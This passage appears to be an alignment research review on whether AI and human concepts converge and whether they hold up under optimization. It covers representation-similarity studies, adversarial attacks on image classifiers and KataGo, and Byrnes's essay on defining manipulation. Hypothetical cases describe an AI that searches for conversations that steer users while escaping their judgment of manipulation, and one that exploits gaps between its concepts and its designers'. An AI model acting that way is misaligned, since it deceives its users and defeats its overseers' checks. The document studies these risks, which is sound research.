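Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of tasks were more alike. They then gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. But the similarity scores only reached 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

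They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also work out an idealized case. Let P(a, b) be the probability that events a and b occur close together. Certain networks that learn to tell such pairs from random ones end up with embeddings f for which

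f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The right side depends only on how often the events occur, alone and together. So if every event corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, a network trained on images and one trained on captions will learn the same similarities.

Real images and captions don't correspond in this way, since "a red car" describes millions of photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that special-purpose systems might not converge and that some of the convergence may come from researchers' preference for human-like systems. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects as unmotivated the idea that they are converging on a deeper reality.

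### Networks that only seem alike

Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two of them.

One is width, the number of values in each embedding. Many measures of overall similarity start from a table of covariances between every value in one network's embeddings and every value in the other's. For two unrelated networks with widths d₁ and d₂ and standardized, independent values, the squared entries of this table still add up to an average of

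d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

Wider networks therefore look more alike unless researchers also use more inputs.

Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 30 layers have 720 pairs, and the highest of 720 independent chance scores will typically be about three standard deviations above the average. Since larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, their scores would rise with size even if their representations weren't converging.

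To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and set the threshold c at the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is (observed − c) / (1 − c), or zero if that is negative.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

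You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the comparison changes two things at once, because the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. They therefore designed a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they joined all 1,024 items into the tree with the smallest total length, then counted how many links two networks' trees had in common. All 204 pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

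You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. They gave each link a weight of exp(−|log r| / τ), where r is the ratio of its lengths in the two networks and a smaller τ is stricter. The tree score kept 83% of its value at τ = 1, 35% at τ = 0.1 and 5.5% at τ = 0.01. The last figure is less bad than it sounds, because at τ = 0.01 a mismatch of only 1% removes most of a link's weight. All three figures are roughly what one would expect if the lengths differed by a fifth on average. More importantly, the advantage of larger models faded as the requirement became stricter.

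Two agents can share a natural latent exactly and still arrange its values at quite different distances, because mutual information stays the same when a variable's values are relabelled one to one. So none of these scores tests for natural latents. They compare arrangements, and a similar arrangement is only indirect evidence of a shared concept.

### Fifteen million candidates

Both re-analyses used the original 1,024 pairs. In such a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture may have little in common with it, because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections.

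The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. In an illustration by Koepke and colleagues, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, agreed much better under the same conditions, so the harder test does not fully explain the drop. Agreement between images and text was stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, always containing the nearest 1% of items.

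Image models and text models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement. The "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is this coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1% of the collection. The tree measure used the same small collection, so it may have the same limitation.

Missing information in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving after 100 to 250 words. By then, their agreement about the ordering of all the distances was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Within single categories the figure was 77–85%, about as good as for the categories' average positions. These results fit a simple split between coarse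 agreement and fine disagreement less well than the neighbour counts do.

They also checked whether stronger language models were still becoming more like vision models. Among 55 language models, the recent ones that did best on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer followed the original trend. The trend partly continued on tests closer to plain text prediction.

The link in the vault example requires more than coarse agreement. The designers need the AI's concept to distinguish a real diamond from a good fake, and both belong to the same broad category.

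### Translation without a dictionary

Text models offer a more demanding test. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) translated one model's embeddings into another's without any text in common between the two sets. It used a million passages for the first model and a different million for the second.

The translator maps both sets of embeddings into a shared space and back out. A second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator is trained to make that network fail. Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back must also return the original, and translation must preserve the similarities between passages.

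The round trip resembles de Blanc's requirement that each world model be able to stand in for the other, and it carries the same risk. If the embeddings had an exact symmetry, the translator could settle on a match that was consistent but wrong. In practice, the correct passage was the closest match among 8,192 new passages in 82–100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. The geometry of ordinary text is evidently irregular enough to determine the match.

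Some of these successes are less impressive than they look, because models built on the same underlying network matched almost perfectly with no translation. Training was also unstable, so the team kept the best of several runs. On medical records, which were unlike the training text, accuracy for models built on different networks was often below 15%. In one case it was 1%, and the correct record ranked about 1,400th on average. Jha and colleagues also limit their conjecture to networks with the same kind of input and the same training objective, which leaves out many of the minds that Wentworth's hypothesis covers.

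### One network, two lists of features

Researchers often look for concepts inside a network with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of features and describes each of the network's internal states as a combination of a few of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random seed that sets their starting values. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders trained from different seeds shared only 30% of their features. The effect appeared in three language models and was stronger for a state-of-the-art type of autoencoder than for an older one.

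The network was identical each time, so this is not evidence that different networks learn different abstractions. But if designers attach a goal to one feature in the dictionary, that feature may disappear when they train the tool again.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) makes the result less alarming. The features that recur carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's states and predict its output. Those that don't recur have little effect individually, mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, and tend to lie in regions that do recur. This is like two surveyors mapping the same field, one with axes running north and east and the other with axes running north-east and north-west. Their maps agree about the field, but a goal that refers to an axis on one map has no clear counterpart on the other.

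### Orbits and chess

Two studies from 2025 looked for cases where a network's concepts differ from people's. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to report the forces on the planets, and searched for a simple formula that matched its answers. The formula they found was not Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. Newton's law is an excellent short summary of these orbits, but the network did not learn it, even though it predicted the orbits well. Wentworth's side can answer that the network only had to predict positions, for which rules of thumb were good enough.

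Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its internal states and kept those that another AI could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four grandmasters then studied positions illustrating these concepts, and all four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions.

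AlphaZero never saw a human game, so shared data can't explain why its concepts made sense to the grandmasters. The grandmasters didn't already have these concepts, which shows that two excellent players can understand the same game through different concepts. But they were able to learn them, so the difference seems to have been in what each side had noticed so far rather than in what it could represent. The study was small, and practice may account for some of the improvement.

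### Shared world or shared source?

Most of the other networks in these experiments learned from data that people produced. Photographs show what people chose to photograph, and texts describe the world in human categories. The large public datasets are also samples of the same internet. If a vision model and a language model both learn the concept of a car, the reason may be that cars are a natural category, or that people photograph and write about cars as units.

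Defenders of Wentworth's view can reply that no single dataset was supposed to be enough. A general-purpose system that learned from photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures together would be much less likely to form idiosyncratic concepts. However, people also chose what to measure in each case, and at what scale. Ordinary cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see. Even in thermodynamics, the usual source of examples for natural abstractions, the entropy of a gas depends on how physicists group its possible states. Data from different scales may also fail to combine into one picture, as physicists' difficulty unifying their theories suggests.

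We can't yet tell which of these explanations is right, because few experiments have tested learners with no human data. For alignment, the less ambitious explanation might be good enough for now. If AI systems share people's concepts because they learn from people, designers can still use those concepts. But this agreement depends on how developers train the systems. It may not hold for an AI that collects its own data at scales people can't observe, which is where a major ontology shift is most likely.

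### Top half or outer rim?

*Abstractions are not Natural* raises a related objection, that convergence comes almost entirely from similarities between the learners. An agent with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". Someone who has never come across a laptop will have no concept of one. An agent with unlimited memory may not need concepts at all, because it can store the right action for every situation. Agents with different goals also need different concepts.

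The essay illustrates the last point with a game on a 6 × 6 grid of black and white pixels. Two agents see the whole grid, move a cursor and flip pixels, and both must use short programs. The first scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the second for making the outer rim white and the inner 4 × 4 square black. The first agent will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". These two pairs of concepts are statistically independent. Each half contains 10 rim pixels and 8 middle pixels, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim.

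The essay concludes that the hypothesis requires learners to be similar in so many ways that it nearly amounts to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

A defender replied in the comments that only one of the conditions is necessary, namely that the agents interact with mostly the same environment. Different senses only make convergence harder. People can't see radio waves, for example, but they developed the concept once they became capable enough. Agents with different goals and constraints should also converge if their situation rewards general-purpose abilities and they actually acquire them. The defender said that a failure to converge in that case would count against the hypothesis. An agent can avoid natural abstractions by simulating everything in detail, but that takes an enormous amount of computation. Narrower agents will use only some of the natural abstractions,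 and which ones may depend on their senses and goals.

This is a good answer to the pixel game. The grid starts in a random state, so it contains no patterns to summarize, and all the structure comes from the agents' goals. Another commenter pointed out that if both agents played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other would do.

The reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test. When a narrow system such as the orbit model fails to find a natural abstraction, defenders of the hypothesis can say the system was not general enough. They do predict, even for narrow systems, that natural abstractions form a discrete set. Learners that find different concepts should therefore be picking from a common list rather than from a continuous range.

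### Convergent abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes the weaker claim that learners arrive at similar abstractions when they face similar pressures and environments, and that the result may also depend on features they happen to share. It draws an analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes, despite having very different ancestors, because all of them had to swim fast through water. But this shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same sea without one, look nothing like sharks.

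Some of the pressures are nearly universal. Computation takes resources in every physical system, so all of them benefit from compression. The essay estimates that an exact description of an apple involves about 10²⁵ quantities, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. Other influences vary between learners, such as their size, their senses and whether they learn from people. The essay's argument suggests that any aliens in our universe would discover arithmetic, geometry and the rough idea of an object. If they also lived at a similar scale and in a similar environment to ours, they would probably have concepts like solid objects, containers and tools. They would be expected to share concepts such as money and promises only if they studied humans.

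Architecture can matter as well. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope-moving task. The predictors had the same design, but each took its input from a different vision model that the team did not train further. Predictors whose vision models were transformers mostly became more alike during training. The predictor that used ResNet, an older convolutional design, remained different from the others in every environment.

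ResNet's predictor was also the worst at most of the tasks, which might explain the difference. But in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based predictors, and its internal states were still the least similar to the reference model's. The reference model was also based on a transformer, and the vision models differed in more than their architecture, so this is only modest evidence that architecture was the cause.

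A defender of natural abstractions complained that the essay doesn't explain how an abstraction shared by many learners could fail to be a feature of the world. In the defender's view, the pressures that matter are to predict well and use few resources, and practically every learner faces both. The defender conceded that if convergence required more than that, the hypothesis would lose the strength that makes it interesting.

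The two hypotheses differ most over concepts such as "good". If "good" is natural, a capable AI that learns from human data should acquire roughly the concept people have, and the agreement should be stable. If it is only convergent, an AI's concept may match people's in every familiar case because of how the AI was trained, but differ elsewhere, as image classifiers' concepts do on adversarial images. The essay leaves open which is true, though the defender guesses that the human concept of "good" is not a natural abstraction.

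## Do shared abstractions hold up under strong optimization?

Most of the evidence that networks and people share concepts comes from ordinary inputs, such as photographs, captions and passages of text. An agent that acts on a concept, or an adversary that attacks it, instead looks for inputs that score well. Two concepts that nearly always agree on ordinary inputs may differ on the inputs this search finds.

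### Buying the cheapest diamond

Suppose a person and an AI both judge which stones are diamonds. Of every 1,000 stones on the market, 500 are diamonds that both accept and 499 are pebbles that both reject. The remaining one is a good glass fake, which the AI accepts and the person rejects. The two agree on 99.9% of stones, and if the AI buys at random from the stones it accepts, only one purchase in 501 is a fake.

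Now let the AI buy the cheapest stone it accepts, and let fakes cost less than any diamond. It then buys a fake whenever it comes across at least one. If it examines n stones, the chance of this is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 1% for 10 stones, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. The two concepts still agree on 99.9% of stones, and only the amount of search has changed.

If fakes cost more than diamonds, a longer search would make the AI less likely to buy a fake. But in general, we should expect fakes to be cheap, because a fake needs only the features the AI checks, not all the features of a diamond. Cases where two concepts differ will therefore often rank near the top of a search, which is why the 2e bound requires a small error in every reachable state, not just on average.

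### How far away the nearest exception is

An adversary can often make only a small change to a given input. This restriction helps less than one might expect when inputs have many dimensions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a search along the inner sphere found mistakes an average of only 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

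A theorem in the same paper explains why. Take any set of points that covers a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions. However the set is arranged, its average distance from a random point is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction counts as up. The best way to keep the set away from other points is to gather it in a cap around one pole, and even a small cap extends nearly to the equator.

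The theorem doesn't depend on what the set contains, so it also applies to the set of points where two concepts disagree. If they disagree on 0.1% of a 500-dimensional sphere, the bound is 3.09/22.4, or about 0.14, which is a tenth of the typical distance between two random points. The bound would double only if the concepts disagreed on just one point in about three billion.

This is only an analogy for images, because photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere. Such errors aren't inevitable on the spheres. A simpler network that could represent the right answer exactly learned it from 50 million points and made no errors. But when Gilmer and colleagues started such a network from a perfect solution and then trained it on a smaller set, its average loss fell while its worst-case loss rose rapidly. After 1,000 steps, a search could find errors.

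### Elephants that turn into dinosaurs

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed in a way people barely notice but that makes a network misclassify it. In a discussion of diamond maximizers, one commenter called such images a small version of the whole problem, because an attacker optimizes against a learned concept. The commenter was hopeful that an AI's learned concept of diamond could work, but that hope depended on the success of research on adversarial images.

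*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* also uses these images as a test. In its example, a classifier confidently labels a picture of an apple as a toaster after a change that people see as faint noise. The essay then cites a classifier with better constraints as evidence that networks can learn much more human-like concepts.

That classifier comes from Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They point out that people see an object through a stream of shifting and partly blurred views, while a classifier usually gets one sharp picture. Their network receives four versions of each picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour. They also found that when an attack makes the network label a picture of a dog as a car, its middle layers can still respond to the dog. They therefore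 combine the predictions of several layers, using a rule that stops one overconfident layer from deciding the result. They say they aimed to build an "anti-Goodhart ensemble".

Attacks on this network often produced changes that people could recognize. The search turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes, and a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the cloud's white pixels as snow. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* concludes that networks trained on internet images learn human-like concepts of elephants and mountains if their design makes them work across scales.

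Researchers measure a network's resistance to attack by its *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly after an attacker changes them within a fixed limit. For small pictures, the usual limit is 8 steps on the 0–255 scale for each colour value. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They did not use the standard defence, *adversarial training*, in which developers train the network on attacked pictures.

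A few months later, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of this robustness appeared only because the attacks were weak. Attackers usually find a harmful change by following the slope of the network's score step by step. The random noise and the voting rule made the slope so jagged that the standard attacks got stuck. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked a version of the network that averaged its layers' votes, and then tried the resulting pictures on the real network. They also averaged the slope over many random versions of each picture.

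| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Basic attack with more steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also using the averaged votes | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from 100 test pictures. The larger and adversarially trained versions were not public, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own copies with the published code. The first version of their report overstated the damage because a bug allowed changes larger than the limit. Fort found the bug, and the table gives the corrected results.

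Even 11% is better than the score of an ordinary network, which is usually about 0%. But the result weakens the essay's evidence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a network will be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people, and this network was a counterexample. Some of the successful new attacks looked meaningful, but others did not. The constraints seem to have made it easier to find changes that look meaningful to people without removing the meaningless-looking ones.

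### Where image robustness stands

Adversarial training has held up better than other empirical defences. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained networks from a public ranking. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a task with ten classes, classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones. It therefore still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked pictures, more than a decade after researchers discovered the problem. Robust networks were also less accurate on ordinary pictures than similar undefended ones, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the test.

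Making a model larger doesn't by itself protect it from attack. *Dithering Defense* (2026) attacked three versions of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, as they searched for matching photographs of buildings. The versions had 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. The largest normally reaches 89% on a precision score, but every attack reduced all three to below 1.6%.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They consider all the pictures that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many dimensions this set has. One of their measures is

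(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of sampled pictures along the i-th independent direction. If the pictures vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the result is k. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. For a standard network, the set for each class had about 3,060 dimensions, while natural pictures of the class had about 10. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every picture, so a small change is enough to enter it.

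Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had about 250. The comparison is somewhat biased against the networks, because people also recognize cats in drawings and noisy pictures, which the natural photographs don't include. Still, most of the pictures Salvatore and colleagues sampled from these sets looked like pure noise. Only a few classes in the most robust networks, such as horses and deer, gave recognizable pictures.

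Adversarial training constrains a network only near natural pictures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested pictures further from natural ones. For each pair of four highly robust classifiers, they used an image generator to search for pictures that the two put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The 1,008 pictures often looked strange, but people mostly agreed on the labels, and the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each classifier matched people's answers only 48.6–51.3% of the time.

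Two classifiers that always give opposite answers can't both match a person, so the four scores had to average 50%. The result is still informative because none of them scored far above the others. If one had shared people's concepts, it would have scored about 86% and the other three about 38%.

Results from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used in the search give a fairer measure. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people judging the same pictures agreed 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did no better. The four original classifiers also scored higher, at 65–72%, on pictures aimed at other pairs. Much of the disagreement is therefore specific to each classifier and appears only when a search targets it. People may have individual blind spots of the same kind, but nobody can easily run such a search against one person's visual system.

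### A ring of stones

Imperfect agreement on "elephant" and "dinosaur" might be due to their lack of exact definitions, but the board game Go has exact rules. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a connected group is captured when no empty point is left next to it. A program that learns by playing against itself practises on a simulator that applies this rule perfectly.

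Go should also favour the defender in other ways. The best programs are far stronger than any human, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and a program doesn't have to play worse to be hard to exploit. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported an attack that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The researchers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose responses it could look up while planning. The adversary learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring and capture it. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to prevent the capture.

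The adversary was a poor player that amateurs could beat, yet it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 continuations per move. The attack could succeed even when KataGo examined up to ten million. One of the researchers learned to play it without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. Human players easily learn to see the threat, so the concept isn't hard. KataGo accurately judged which groups would survive in the positions that arise when it plays itself, but not in the positions the attack created.

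In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start some practice games from hand-written positions that contained the trap. The second was a more systematic version that alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because convolutional networks combine information from small patches of the board and might have trouble with large rings.

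| Defence | New attack | Continuations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks the program had already seen. With the hand-written positions, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But after a little more training, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program, that adversary won 92% of its games with a slight variation on its old strategy. People could hardly tell some of the rings apart, but a defender that had learned to handle one kind still lost to another. The "gift" attack, which was new, led KataGo to give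 up two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing.

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 continuations. The vision transformer also lost to attacks, so convolutional networks can't be the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is responsible. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

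Nobody seems to have published a newer test of the strongest programs, so it is unclear whether current versions have the same weakness. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (October 2026) reports a related finding about a language-based Go model. The model had to judge whether a move puts a group in *atari*, meaning that one more move could capture it. In each of 1,000 pairs of positions, a move caused atari in one position but not the other. The model answered both correctly in 14.6% of pairs and answered "atari" both times in 58.1%. It may rely on local features that usually accompany atari. Nobody had searched for positions that would fool this model, so the result shows only how a learner can miss an exactly defined concept by tracking its usual signs.

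### An agent that doesn't try to fool itself

In both tests, someone outside the system was searching for its mistakes. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that an agent acting on a concept has no reason to run such a search against itself. Turner therefore thinks designers don't need a concept that would withstand it.

Turner's example is a mother who wants her child to take school seriously. She could make the child care about getting high evaluations from her, or about working hard. A child who wants high evaluations benefits from any flaw in her judgement, so her judgement would have to be flawless for every plan the child could think of. A child who cares about working hard uses a rough idea of hard work to choose among the few plans that come to mind, and gains nothing from a plan that fits that idea without being hard work.

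On this view, a person's values are many influences on decisions, each active in certain contexts. Turner doubts that anything in the brain computes a True Name for those values, one that would be safe to maximize. People can still pursue what they value, because their values guide the search for plans rather than being what the search maximizes.

Turner also expects capable agents to think about their own thinking. For example, an agent that values diamonds might consider simulating a persuasive superintelligence. If it predicts that this would leave it with false beliefs and fewer diamonds, it will drop the plan as it would any other bad plan. Such an agent would be like a buyer in the stone market who looks at ten stones from a familiar dealer and distrusts bargains. Looking at only ten stones by itself limits the risk of a fake to 1%.

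This is a good criticism of arguments that assume an agent picks the best of all possible plans. No real agent does that, and the assumption exposes every error in the agent's evaluations. Turner accepts that agents will still make some mistakes but expects them to be much smaller than those an unlimited search would find.

Critics questioned the distinction between the two kinds of agent. Turner had sketched a program that starts with an empty plan, generates a few changes, keeps one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats. One critic said this looked like an ordinary optimizer that searches for high scores. Turner replied that the part that suggests changes also matters, because an agent rewarded in training for getting diamonds will tend to suggest ways of getting diamonds, not ways of deceiving its own evaluator. But Turner admitted having no satisfactory definition of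 the difference. The critic answered that the argument then depends on what training rewarded, which Turner's comparison of the two kinds of agent had left out.

Another critic asked whose concept the agent is supposed to protect. Suppose the agent's concept of diamond differs slightly from its designers'. The agent will avoid plans that would fool it by its own standards, but a plan that exploits the difference between the two concepts will look to the agent like a clever way to make diamonds. Turner answered that someone with different tastes isn't searching for mistakes in yours, just as a child who likes mocha isn't exploiting a parent's preference for lattes.

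That is true, but the buyer in the stone market wasn't trying to fool anyone either. It wanted a cheap diamond, and by its own standards it got one. Turner's argument explains why an agent might not deceive itself, but the link fails because the agent's concept differs from the designers', and the argument doesn't remove that difference. How often the agent's plans involve cases where the two concepts disagree still depends on how widely it searches and whether those cases look attractive to it.

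Some critics expected the search to widen as agents matured. One imagined the hard-working child moving to an island to live with an indulgent grandmother. Habits learned at school would no longer help, so the child would have to adopt "work hard" as an explicit goal and plan for it. The critic expected capable agents to do this with all their values, like a kind person who turns their moral feelings into a strict theory and then follows it to extremes. Turner replied that an agent that cares about diamonds would try to avoid changing itself in ways that led to fewer diamonds. The agent would then have to solve an alignment problem for its own successors.

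Another objection was that "valuing humans" is vague even without any attempt to deceive. An agent might decide that keeping people alive but unconscious counts as valuing them. Turner's argument doesn't answer this objection, since the agent could reach that conclusion by thinking carefully about a concept that is too vague to rule it out.

### Searches that remain

Even an agent of the kind Turner describes would face at least three kinds of search. One is training, which adjusts the network's parameters toward whatever earns a high score, including behavior that exploits flaws in the scoring. Turner responds that designers need at most to reward the agent correctly in situations that actually arise, until it is capable enough to steer its own training. That is much easier than judging every possible plan, but it still leaves open what the agent learns from those situations. For example,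 a mother who rewards hard work might raise a child who values difficulty, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

A planning agent that is useful because it finds solutions nobody thought of has to consider unfamiliar plans, where its concepts are least likely to match its designers'. A cautious agent can avoid plans it expects to misjudge by its own standards, but it can't recognize plans that it judges correctly by those standards and its designers would judge differently.

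Other agents carry out the third search, so the agent doesn't control it. KataGo's opponents, rather than KataGo itself, looked for positions that would fool it, and the adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender needed less than 5% of that defender's computing power. Other agents can also change how common the exceptions are. Once sellers learn which fakes the AI accepts, they have a reason to make more of them, and the 99.9% agreement measured on the old market no longer applies.

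## Do concepts such as manipulation and agency survive a more accurate world model?

The AI in the stone market had a flawed concept of diamond, but diamonds are real. Some concepts that alignment researchers hope to define may refer to nothing. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the everyday concept of manipulation is one of these. His argument also covers empowerment and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down).

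Byrnes wants a definition of manipulation for a practical reason. He considers AI designs with motives modelled on human ones, including a desire for some outcome, such as more pleasure in the world, and a desire to follow social norms. Such an AI might obey every norm while gradually talking people into norms that suit the outcome it wants. A ban on manipulation would prevent this if somebody could state it precisely.

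### From free will to manipulation

Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. Most people would say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. Byrnes explains this judgement and draws a conclusion from it in five steps:

1. People tell counsel from manipulation by tracing an action back to its origin. Ahmed acted freely if the action began in Ahmed's own will, and Bob manipulated Ahmed if it began in Bob's.
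2. In this picture a will is a first cause, so nothing further back explains what it wants.
3. Nothing in the world matches the picture. Biology, circumstances and other people help to cause even a person's deepest desires.
4. A capable AI's concepts will come to track the world as it is, and its desires will attach to those concepts.
5. A rule against manipulation that relies on the old concept will therefore stop constraining the AI's plans.

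The first three steps show only that free will, as people imagine it, has no successor in a better ontology. Manipulation might still have one, as heat did after scientists abandoned the theory that it was a fluid. Byrnes accepts this, and says in the comments that the account of free will mainly prepares for a survey of possible replacements. Byrnes thinks people can be confident that "sock" has some definition, because socks exist, but should not assume the same about manipulation. Byrnes's "current guess" is that these concepts probably have no True Name, or none that would help with alignment. That conclusion depends on every replacement in the survey failing.

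One commenter challenged the first step by describing the button case without the concept of free will. Bob says something false, Ahmed believes it and acts on it, and the result serves Bob's preferences instead of Ahmed's. This description needs only beliefs, preferences and truth, so the concept of a lie seems to survive. But the description doesn't cover an AI that changes what Ahmed prefers, because there are then no fixed preferences to judge the result by.

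People are an obvious counterexample to the fourth and fifth steps. Many reject uncaused free will in theory, yet they still think in terms of it and manage to help one another. Byrnes compares this to the illusion that the moon follows someone walking at night. A NASA engineer can have that illusion and still plot accurate lunar trajectories, because the engineer uses a different model for the work. An AI that planned with a better model of people might likewise plan without the concept of manipulation, which would remain in the model it no longer used. Byrnes adds that people who become good at influencing others mostly keep doing it and call it inspiration or leadership.

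Even if the fourth step is right, an AI could still learn which actions people *call* manipulation, as an atheist can learn which remarks believers find blasphemous. But a rule that relies on people's judgments is a different kind of rule and has a different weakness.

### Letting people judge

Several commenters on Byrnes's essay thought people's judgments about what is manipulative would be good enough. One suggested telling the AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases so the user could decide.

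A critic imagined that the AI also has a slight liking for pink ponies. The AI could search through possible conversations for the one that leads to the most ponies without the user calling the conversation manipulation. The user would object if they saw the whole search, but they never object in the chosen conversation. In the notation D(L(world)), L is the user's verdict, and the search finds states in which L returns "no manipulation" for the wrong reason.

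The defender answered that an AI that sincerely wanted to follow the instruction would not look for ways around it. The defender added that if an honest AI convinced people they wanted ponies, then perhaps they really liked ponies. The first answer assumes that training has already made the instruction outweigh the AI's other desires. The second treats whatever people end up wanting as the standard, which makes successful persuasion impossible to criticize.

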